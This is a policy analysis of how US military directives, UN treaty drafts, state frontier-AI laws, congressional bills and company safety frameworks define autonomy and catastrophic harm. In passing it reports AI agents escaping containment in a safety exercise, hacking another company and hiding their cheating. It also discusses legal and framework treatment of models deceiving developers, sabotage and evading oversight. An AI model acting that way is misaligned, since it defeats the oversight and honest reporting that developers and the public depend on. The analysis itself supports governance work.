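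Without figures, it is hard to judge whether the review is strict. If there were few reviews, outsiders could not tell whether the services rarely want such weapons, the prospect of review deters them, or programs fit their weapons into the exemptions. Even a complete list of approvals would not be enough, because it would leave out weapons that the department decided it didn't need to review.

Critics of the directive object most to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" because it sets no minimum. American officials have said this is deliberate. A 2018 government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons and situations. Human judgment in this sense doesn't require manual control, so a commander who decides when, where and why to release a weapon may have exercised enough of it, even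 if the weapon then chooses what to hit. People who want a person to decide on each attack think this gives up most of what they are asking for.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who headed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy when it revised the directive, is among its best-known defenders. He has argued that the directive is meant to ensure that weapons work as intended and that people remain responsible for using them, and that it was never a ban. On this view, commanders have their own reasons to reject an unpredictable weapon, since it could hit their own troops. The American government has also argued that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and harm fewer civilians.

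Both sides have a point. Commanders have a strong motive to avoid weapons that endanger their own side, and the directive's testing requirements reinforce it. That motive is weaker when the people at risk are civilians in another country, and weaker still in a losing war, when a waiver would be most tempting. Tests could support the claim about accuracy for a given weapon in a given setting. The claim is therefore a reason to test the weapon, but it does little to show who should be allowed to skip the review.

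### The 2026 revision and the dispute with Anthropic

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, a deadline that fell in September. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the public one, and what a revision changes cannot be reliably determined. A separate law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any modification and explain the reasons.

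Just Security had argued that the directive needed an update, not an overhaul. It mainly asked for a clearer account of how tightly an operator must define a specific target group. It also pointed to AI agents that would plan military operations and propose courses of action to commanders, which Scale AI calls "agentic warfare". Such an agent might do much of the target selection without being part of any weapon, and the directive's categories describe weapon systems. A headquarters could use software to rank 500 targets and have an officer approve them in bulk, and every missile it then fired could still count as semi-autonomous.

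In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic did not want it used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires senior approval for many of them, but it does not prohibit them, and the department can revise or waive its own policy. Using Claude in a weapon that had received approval or a waiver could be lawful, so a promise to obey the law would not have given Anthropic the limit it wanted.

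"Fully autonomous" was also an ambiguous term to use in a contract. The directive's glossary defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not fully autonomous ones. The Congressional Research Service reads the term as excluding supervised weapons. Under that reading, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would still allow Claude to be used for a weapon that chose its own targets while a person watched, even though the directive treats that weapon as autonomous. A company that wants to rule out both supervised and fully autonomous weapons has to name the actions that a person must approve.

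### "Lethal" at the United Nations

Diplomats have been arguing over the same boundaries under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, according to its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch (automatic transcript of preparatory talks, United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report by consensus, with a set of elements for a possible agreement.

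*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes paragraph 25 of the report, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The system must be "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target "in a way that results in loss of life", and of doing so "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This description sets a severity threshold, since a weapon must be lethal as well as autonomous, whereas the American definition covers both lethal and non-lethal force.

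Earlier drafts had given lethality much less weight. The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a system that could identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A clause below this description said that a weapon still counted if troops could use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy objects or cause injuries. In January, Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reported that the chair's team had changed "death" to "loss of life" and removed wording that defined "lethal". By September, loss of life had moved into the main description.

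How much this narrows the description depends on how one reads "capable of". If it covers any weapon that could kill, nearly any armed drone that selects its own targets qualifies, including one sold for use against vehicles, because a strike could kill the crew. If it covers only weapons whose normal use results in deaths, a state could call the same drone an anti-equipment weapon and argue that the description doesn't apply. The first reading is more natural and much harder to evade, because relabeling the drone doesn't change what its warhead can do.

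A lethality test focuses attention on the gravest cases and exempts devices such as jammers and net-throwing drones. But it might also exempt a weapon that blinds or maims people without killing them, or one that attacks only empty buildings, even if one of those buildings houses a city's water pumps and people later die for lack of clean water. The quoted text does not specify whether such indirect deaths count.

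The following table compares some of these cases under the American directive and the September wording.

| Weapon | US senior review? | Within the September UN description? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator picked | No | Probably not, because a person selected the target |
| Supervised gun on a crewed ship that fires at incoming missiles | No | Yes if the ability to kill is enough and a watching sailor isn't an intervention; otherwise no |
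| Drone that searches for and bombs any tank of one model | Yes | Yes |
| Unsupervised beam that disables drones' electronics | No | Probably not |
| Cyber weapon that chooses which substations to shut down | No | Unclear |

The two texts also differ on which components count as part of a weapon. Until 2026, drafts of the UN text required components to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon. The new wording, "operating together", allows a much looser link. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, different sensors might spot targets on different days, so the combination that counts as an autonomous weapon could keep changing.

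Because the description is so broad, a state could not easily avoid it by housing the target-selecting software separately from the missile. But Article 36 reviews might then have to cover radars and data centres that feed the network, and according to EJIL: Talk!, it is unclear whether the drafters intended this. The American directive has the opposite problem of being too narrow, because it excludes unarmed platforms.

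The December draft would also have counted a weapon as autonomous even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. That is close to the American rule that a class of targets isn't a specific target group. Under either approach, a drone that a person instructs to attack "any tank" would still count as autonomous.

### What the Red Cross wanted to add

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, endorsed the description in the July draft of the report. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called paragraph 25 essential and urged states not to reduce its scope. The ICRC mainly objected to what the draft allowed such weapons to do.

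The ICRC wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It had difficulty imagining realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. A weapon that recognises a human shape would also have to recognise when a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also warned that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire such weapons.

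The ICRC proposed a second limit, under which the only objects autonomous weapons should attack are those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it stops being one when they get off and schoolchildren get on. A tank is much less likely to change status between the weapon's launch and its strike. Earlier drafts had contained a similar limit, and the ICRC wanted it restored.

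Both proposals use the type of target as a stand-in for severity, as the American exemptions do with "materiel". In the United States, an autonomous weapon that targets people needs approval from senior officials, while under the ICRC's proposal no state could have one. The ICRC's proposal is also more precise about objects, since a bus is materiel but isn't military by nature. A ban on certain targets has an advantage over a lethality test because a commander knows before launch what kind of target the weapon will look for, but nobody can be sure whether anyone will die.

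### The November conference

Several states were unhappy with the September report even though they had joined the consensus. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Austria still wanted to start negotiating a protocol. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It argued that existing law already applied and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control, which would let each state set the autonomy threshold for its own weapons.

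Nicole van Rooijen, director of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The philanthropic group Lex International also named India and Israel as opponents of negotiations. Human Rights Watch was more positive about the report. Its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not reflect all the progress the experts had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

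The decision fell to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which was scheduled for 16–20 November 2026 and ended a day late. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. But the conference decides by consensus, so a large majority isn't enough. The United States preferred voluntary norms, Russia raised procedural objections, and the proposal failed.

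The states agreed instead that the expert group should "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the group finishes drafting. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

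For now, the September description does not require states to seek approval. A state that builds an autonomous weapon has to comply with the existing laws of war, with Article 36 if it has joined the protocol, and with any further checks it has set for itself. The wording could matter a great deal later, because the experts will probably start from it and any single state can block a change to it.

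## How do frontier AI laws define a catastrophe?

Under the UN experts' description, a weapon can count as lethal even if it could kill only one person. American laws on frontier models set a much higher severity threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, treats a risk as catastrophic only if more than 50 people could die or be seriously hurt, or if property damage could exceed $1 billion. The harm must also happen in one of three ways, one of which covers cyberattacks and certain other crimes that the model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". New York has adopted nearly the same definition, and two proposals in Congress borrow from it.

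### The definition, clause by clause

In AGORA's copy of the act, the definition is one long sentence followed by a list of exclusions. It is easier to follow with letters:

- F: the risk is foreseeable and material.
- C: the developer's work would materially contribute to the harm.
- S: a single incident would pass the threshold for people or property.
- W: the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
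- N: the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.
- K: the model's conduct is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- E: the model evades the control of its developer or user.
- X: an exclusion applies.

catastrophic risk = F and C and S and (W or (N and K) or E) and not X

The autonomy test, N, applies only to K. A chatbot that gives expert help with a nerve agent to a terrorist has almost no autonomy, but it can still pose a catastrophic risk under W. E implies some autonomy, because a model that evades control is acting against someone's wishes, but it can apply even when a person is supervising, such as when an engineer watches an agent ignore her order to stop.

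Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough. Casualties and property damage are counted separately, so an attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count. All the harm must come from a single incident, which gives a developer a reason to argue that a long campaign was several smaller incidents.

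The act's test of likelihood is whether a risk is "foreseeable and material." In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer would anticipate it, and material if it is large enough to matter. The act doesn't define either word or attach a probability to them. One company could treat a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack as material while another dismissed it, and it would be hard to prove either wrong.

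The developer's work must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only cause or even the main one. The act covers storing a model as well as developing, using and deploying it, so a developer also has to consider what thieves might do with a stolen copy.

The definition has three exclusions. The first covers information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This exclusion applies if the information is in a textbook, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, so an autonomous weapon that the Pentagon uses lawfully is outside the definition regardless of how many people it kills. The third covers harm from a combination of a model and other software, if the model did not materially contribute.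 It adds little because the main clause already has a similar test.

SB 53's definition also probably excludes some deadly accidents. Suppose System C, the imaginary program that runs a chemical plant's valves by itself, opens the wrong valve and the gas kills 60 people. The program gave no help with a weapon, attacked no computer, and was doing the job its user gave it. Murder and assault require a guilty state of mind, which is hard to find in a mistaken command. A simple conjunctive rule, by contrast, would cover System C.

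### What depends on the definition

The act covers companies based on the amount of computing used to train their models, not on the definition of a catastrophe. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. These companies have duties even if they think none of their models could cause a catastrophe.

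The definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers developers must assess and report. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that reads the definition narrowly can leave a danger out of all these documents.

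Some disclosures don't depend on the definition of a catastrophe. Every frontier developer has to publish basic facts with each new model, such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use.

The rules on reporting incidents are mixed. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Two kinds don't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk:

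- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), if this results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury

For these, a single injured person is enough. The other two kinds depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

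A serious incident in 2026 may have fallen outside these categories. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They also tried to hide their cheating. California's rule on loss of control did not require a report if nobody was hurt. Its rule on deception might have, depending on what the exercise was designed to elicit and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer would be the first to judge both points.

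The definition also affects which whistleblowers the act protects. The act covers safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, including risks from a frontier developer's smaller foundation models. An employee worried about attacks that people direct using the company's model might not qualify on that ground, though California's general whistleblower law would still apply.

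### One cyberattack, three levels of supervision

Suppose criminals rent an AI agent that runs on a frontier model. The agent breaks into a logistics company, wipes its data and wrecks its equipment, causing $1.2 billion in property damage in one incident. The developer could have foreseen such an attack, and its model contributed materially to the damage. What the criminals did during the attack determines whether the damage came from a catastrophic risk.

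In the first version, a person names the target and goes to bed, and the agent does everything else. This looks like conduct without meaningful human oversight, which the definition covers. A lawyer could object that the person chose the target, which would be enough to make a missile semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. A court would probably reject that reading, because if choosing a target counted as oversight, the oversight clause would apply only to agents that attack without being asked, and the clause on evading control would already cover most of those.

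In the second version, the agent plans 60 steps and one of the criminals approves them in three batches of 20. The act doesn't settle this case, because it doesn't define "meaningful" or set a share of steps that a person must check. The definition applies only when meaningful oversight is absent, so three real decisions might be enough to take the attack outside it. But if the criminal approved the steps without understanding them, a court could find that the oversight was only nominal.

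Attacks like this have already happened. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The known damage was far below $1 billion, but a larger attack of the same kind would raise this question about the word "meaningful".

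California's privacy regulations provide a test of human involvement. SB 53 does not, and a court applying SB 53 would not have to use the privacy test. Using it would have the strange result that a careless hacker's attack would count under SB 53, but an attack by an expert who carefully read every batch of output would not, because he would pass the test.

In the third version, a criminal directs every step. The cyberattack clause clearly doesn't apply, because a person supervised the conduct. The agent also didn't help with a listed weapon. It is hard to argue that the agent evaded control, since it followed its user's instructions, even if the user tricked it into ignoring the developer's restrictions. The developer therefore probably doesn't have to report the attack, even though it did $1.2 billion in damage.

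The formula for expected harm in the first section assumes that a human reviewer wants to catch errors that would cause harm. An attacker who supervises an agent wants the harm to happen, so his oversight corrects the agent's mistakes and makes the attack more likely to succeed. A court could account for this by reading "oversight" as oversight meant to prevent harm, but the act doesn't include those words.

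The problem is smaller for frameworks than for incident reports. A framework deals with what could happen, so if a model could carry out the attack alone and someone might foreseeably let it, the developer has to address that risk, even if every attacker so far has closely supervised the model. The gap is widest for models that can do serious damage only with an expert's guidance. A large developer that fails to file a required report faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, about 0.08% of the damage in this example.

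### Why limit the definition to autonomous crimes?

In its findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature mentions catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. It doesn't explain there why hacking should count only when no human supervises it. California Legislature (2025) lists the groups behind the bill as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

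The most likely reason is that existing law already deals with people who use tools to commit crimes. In *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from his office, Democratic congressman Brad Sherman of California distinguishes AI "as a tool in human hands" from AI that becomes a "creature" with its own objectives, and his bill concentrates on the second. The police have a suspect when a person directs every step of an attack, but when an AI agent acts alone, it may be unclear whether anyone had the intent that a crime requires.

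That is a good reason to write new criminal or liability rules for autonomous systems, but a weaker reason to limit SB 53, which doesn't punish attacks. The act requires developers to plan for catastrophes and report them, and prosecuting the hacker does neither. The autonomy test also does little to spare developers paperwork about petty crime, because the $1 billion threshold already does that. The "materially contribute" clause already excludes cases where the model added little to what the criminal could have done anyway. The only attacks left for the autonomy test to exclude are billion-dollar ones to which the model contributed materially while a person supervised.

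A developer that interprets the test in its own favor is also unlikely to be caught. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state must rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce the act. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and without an incident report, the attorney general may not know there is anything to investigate.

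From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This duty does not cover "catastrophic risk", so the act schedules no review of that definition's 50-person threshold or autonomy test.

### From "limited" to "no meaningful" oversight

California's first attempt, SB 1047, had a looser autonomy test than the present law. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of the present law. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Harm from crimes in general would have counted only if the model acted with "limited human oversight, intervention,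 or supervision", so an agent under some supervision could still count.

SB 1047 had no autonomy test for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It covered both a model that carried out the attack and one that only gave precise instructions for it, if the attack caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If the target in the example had been a power grid, the bill would have covered all three versions.

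New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. *Guide to the RAISE Act* puts the act's severity threshold at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The autonomy test in that version was "no meaningful human intervention".

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of its text with California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed to use much of California's text but keep several of New York's provisions. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* records that she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

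New York's amended definition, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), adopts California's threshold of more than 50 people and its longer phrase about autonomy. The lower threshold brings more harms within the law, but the longer phrase excludes some, because oversight, intervention and supervision must now all be absent.

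New York's 2025 test covered only attacks carried out without human intervention. The 2026 wording makes the definition narrower, because the attack must also lack human oversight and supervision. Suppose someone watches an agent carry out an attack and never stops it, though they could. The attack would have met the 2025 test, but it may not meet the 2026 one, because watching could count as oversight or supervision. The original test mainly exempted attacks with a human in the loop, and the new one may also exempt attacks with a human on the loop.

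### Proposals in Congress

On 2 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) that draws on California's wording. It keeps the three routes and the numbers but doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. It also replaces "materially contribute" with harm "as a result of" the model's conduct, which a court might read as a stricter test of causation. For weapons, the test is whether the model's help is publicly available instead of whether it is at an expert's level.

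Obernolte's later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (22 July 2026), restores the single-incident requirement and the phrase "materially contribute". It also adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons, and its provision on weapons has no autonomy test. If the agent in the example helped to develop the attack program in a way that wasn't publicly available, the attack could count even if a person directed every step. The bill's definitions don't explain what a cyber weapon is, so the argument would be about the meaning of "weapon" instead of "meaningful".

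| Text | Severity threshold | Autonomy test for crimes | Cyberattack that a person directs step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties or at least $500 million | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Counts if it hits critical infrastructure |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 people or $1 billion | "no meaningful human intervention" | Doesn't count |
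| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion, in a single incident | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Doesn't count |
| Great American AI Act draft | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | "no meaningful human oversight or intervention" | Doesn't count |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion, in a single incident | "no meaningful human oversight or intervention" | Could count as help with a cyber weapon |

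The FRONTIER Act also requires a developer that loses control of a model to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, even if no one is hurt. That would probably cover an episode like the Hugging Face attack. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess how well they control catastrophic risks, which could then question what the developer had left out.

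Sherman took a different approach in June. His proposal, in U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would widen a definition in a larger bill to include any AI process that "may possess" at least one of four sets of traits. The first is the ability to threaten the continuity of government or cause a widespread loss of human control over critical systems, which is a severity test with no numerical threshold. The others are signs of self-awareness, signs of ambition, and signs of self-preservation or of avoiding shutdown, which are closer to autonomy than to severity. The phrases "may possess" and "one or more indicator properties" set a very low bar, and researchers do not agree on how to recognise self-awareness in a machine.

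The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), these include being able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and being able to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying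 the system's own functions.

This rule applies when any one of its conditions is met, and it sets no threshold of deaths or dollars. The ban depends on what the system can do, not on human oversight, so a company could not avoid it by having an engineer approve each of its research agent's actions. The company would have to dispute the ability itself, for example by arguing that a speed-up is not "great".

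Reason's main objection is that the bill would ban systems for what they could do, whether or not they have done harm. But SB 53 also deals with possible harm, so that alone doesn't set the ban apart. Reason's objection to the bill's scope is stronger. When they announced the bill, its sponsors described current models as able to hack computers and automate AI research, so by their account the ban would cover AI that people already use. Reason also cites METR, an independent evaluator, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, mostly because of AI's help with research.

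The sponsors may want the bill to cover today's most advanced models. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Sanders told reporters that companies whose leaders admit they are losing control should not be free to build more advanced products, and he compared the possible damage to Chernobyl or a pandemic. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that other industries don't set safety rules according to their own tolerance for risk. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

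### When meeting the definition protects the developer

An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Senate Bill 3444), would use the same kind of definition to limit developers' liability. It defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm must come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct "with no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a human did it.

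A developer would not be liable for such harm if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. Victims could no longer win by showing only that the developer had been careless.

This reverses the usual incentives. If an agent acting alone kills 100 people in a way that would be a crime, the shield applies, but if it kills 99, the families can sue for negligence. The bill also includes crimes of negligence, so the valve accident at System C's chemical plant, which California's definition probably doesn't cover, could qualify for protection if it killed 100 people instead of 60.

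OpenAI backed the bill, which was in a Senate committee in the spring of 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that it was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill, Senate Bill 3261, which would require developers to publish safety plans and would make them liable for certain harms to children.

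If both states had such laws, a developer whose agent had caused the $1.2 billion attack would have reason to argue opposite positions from the same logs. It could avoid reporting the attack in California by showing that the criminals had supervised the agent closely, and avoid paying for the damage in Illinois by showing that they had hardly intervened.

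## How do AI companies' safety policies set their thresholds?

California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but lets each company choose its own thresholds. Companies were already writing such frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks later served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

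All three companies use much the same procedure. Each names a dangerous capability, tests new models for it, and applies stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. For example, a company might decide that a chatbot needs filters on its answers, and better protection against theft, once it could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Crossing one threshold is usually enough to trigger safeguards, so these policies are mostly disjunctive rules.

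### Misuse or autonomy

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it had "low-level autonomous capabilities". Either condition alone was enough.

Anthropic compared the risk of misuse with what people could already do using search engines and textbooks. It measured autonomy with a list of tasks related to gathering resources and surviving in the real world without help. A model met the autonomy condition if it succeeded at 50% of them overall, with nobody intervening to stop it. Abilities also counted if the model could gain them through further work costing less than 1% as much as its training. Adding a human reviewer can take a Californian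 employer outside the privacy regulations, but it would not have changed whether a model met Anthropic's condition, because the test measured what the model could do.

Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dollar figure is at least 200 times California's $1 billion threshold, so a cyberattack that caused $1.2 billion in damage would have been far too small to count. But under the autonomy condition, a model that could copy itself and pay for its own servers needed level 3 safeguards even if it could provide no information about weapons, and no one had to show how it would cause a catastrophe.

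### How general autonomy dropped out

Anthropic's 2023 policy required level 3 safeguards for a model that passed half of the autonomy tasks, even if it could not help anyone build a weapon. In October 2024, Anthropic revised the policy so that the same result was only a "checkpoint" that led to more tests and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic had decided that these abilities did not justify level 3 protection, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

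The same revision added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up progress.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and the company still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers help for people with basic technical training, and the other covers models that can replace scarce experts in developing new weapons. The third threshold covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. Misaligned systems have goals their developers did not intend. The fourth covers automated research.

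Crossing any of the policy's four thresholds calls for stronger safeguards, but the threshold for misaligned systems is crossed only if several conditions hold at once. The company has to be relying heavily on the system and giving it extensive access to sensitive assets, and the system has to have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The imaginary model wouldn't cross this threshold if it ran only on an isolated test computer. That seems reasonable, because cutting off a model's access to important systems makes it safer.

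Anthropic's current policy no longer has a separate entry for the lower research threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. The timing looks bad because the threshold disappeared just as models approached it. However, Anthropic had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. In the current policy, Anthropic also concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for research.

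OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar changes. OpenAI's first framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and "model autonomy". A high enough score in any of them could block a release. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced model autonomy with AI self-improvement and made "long-range autonomy" a research category, meaning the company studies it but has not set a level at which safeguards become mandatory. Google DeepMind's first framework had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented computers. The company dropped that threshold in February 2025 and added thresholds for models that could reason well enough to evade human oversight.

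Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies stopped treating a model's general ability to survive and spread on its own as enough to require stronger safeguards. A good argument for this change is that a model that can rent a server hasn't hurt anyone, and safeguards cost money and make a product less useful. But the old test could have given early warning of dangers that nobody had thought to list.

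The table compares Anthropic's current policy with OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", with no number | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | "Severe" harm, with no number |
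| Areas with thresholds (one is enough) | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research |
| Threshold for AI research | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles and AI is plausibly a substantial cause | High: every researcher in effect gains a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past, or a model could do the work of any AI research team at Google at a similar cost |
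| General autonomy | Counts only in combination with reliance, access and a capacity for subterfuge | Research category | Exploratory work on models that could undermine human control |

OpenAI still considers autonomy in its other categories. For example, a model can reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. This criterion combines severity with autonomy, but a model can also reach the level in other ways.

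Anthropic is the only one of the three without a threshold for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment of its own models, Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thinks the company needs to deal with them in practice. California's definition of "catastrophic risk" covers unsupervised cyberattacks. Anthropic addresses that definition in separate documents, so one company can use two meanings of the term at once.

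### From a promise to a recommendation

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what its rivals did. It argued in a footnote that the danger from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because that reasoning would lead to a "race to the bottom".

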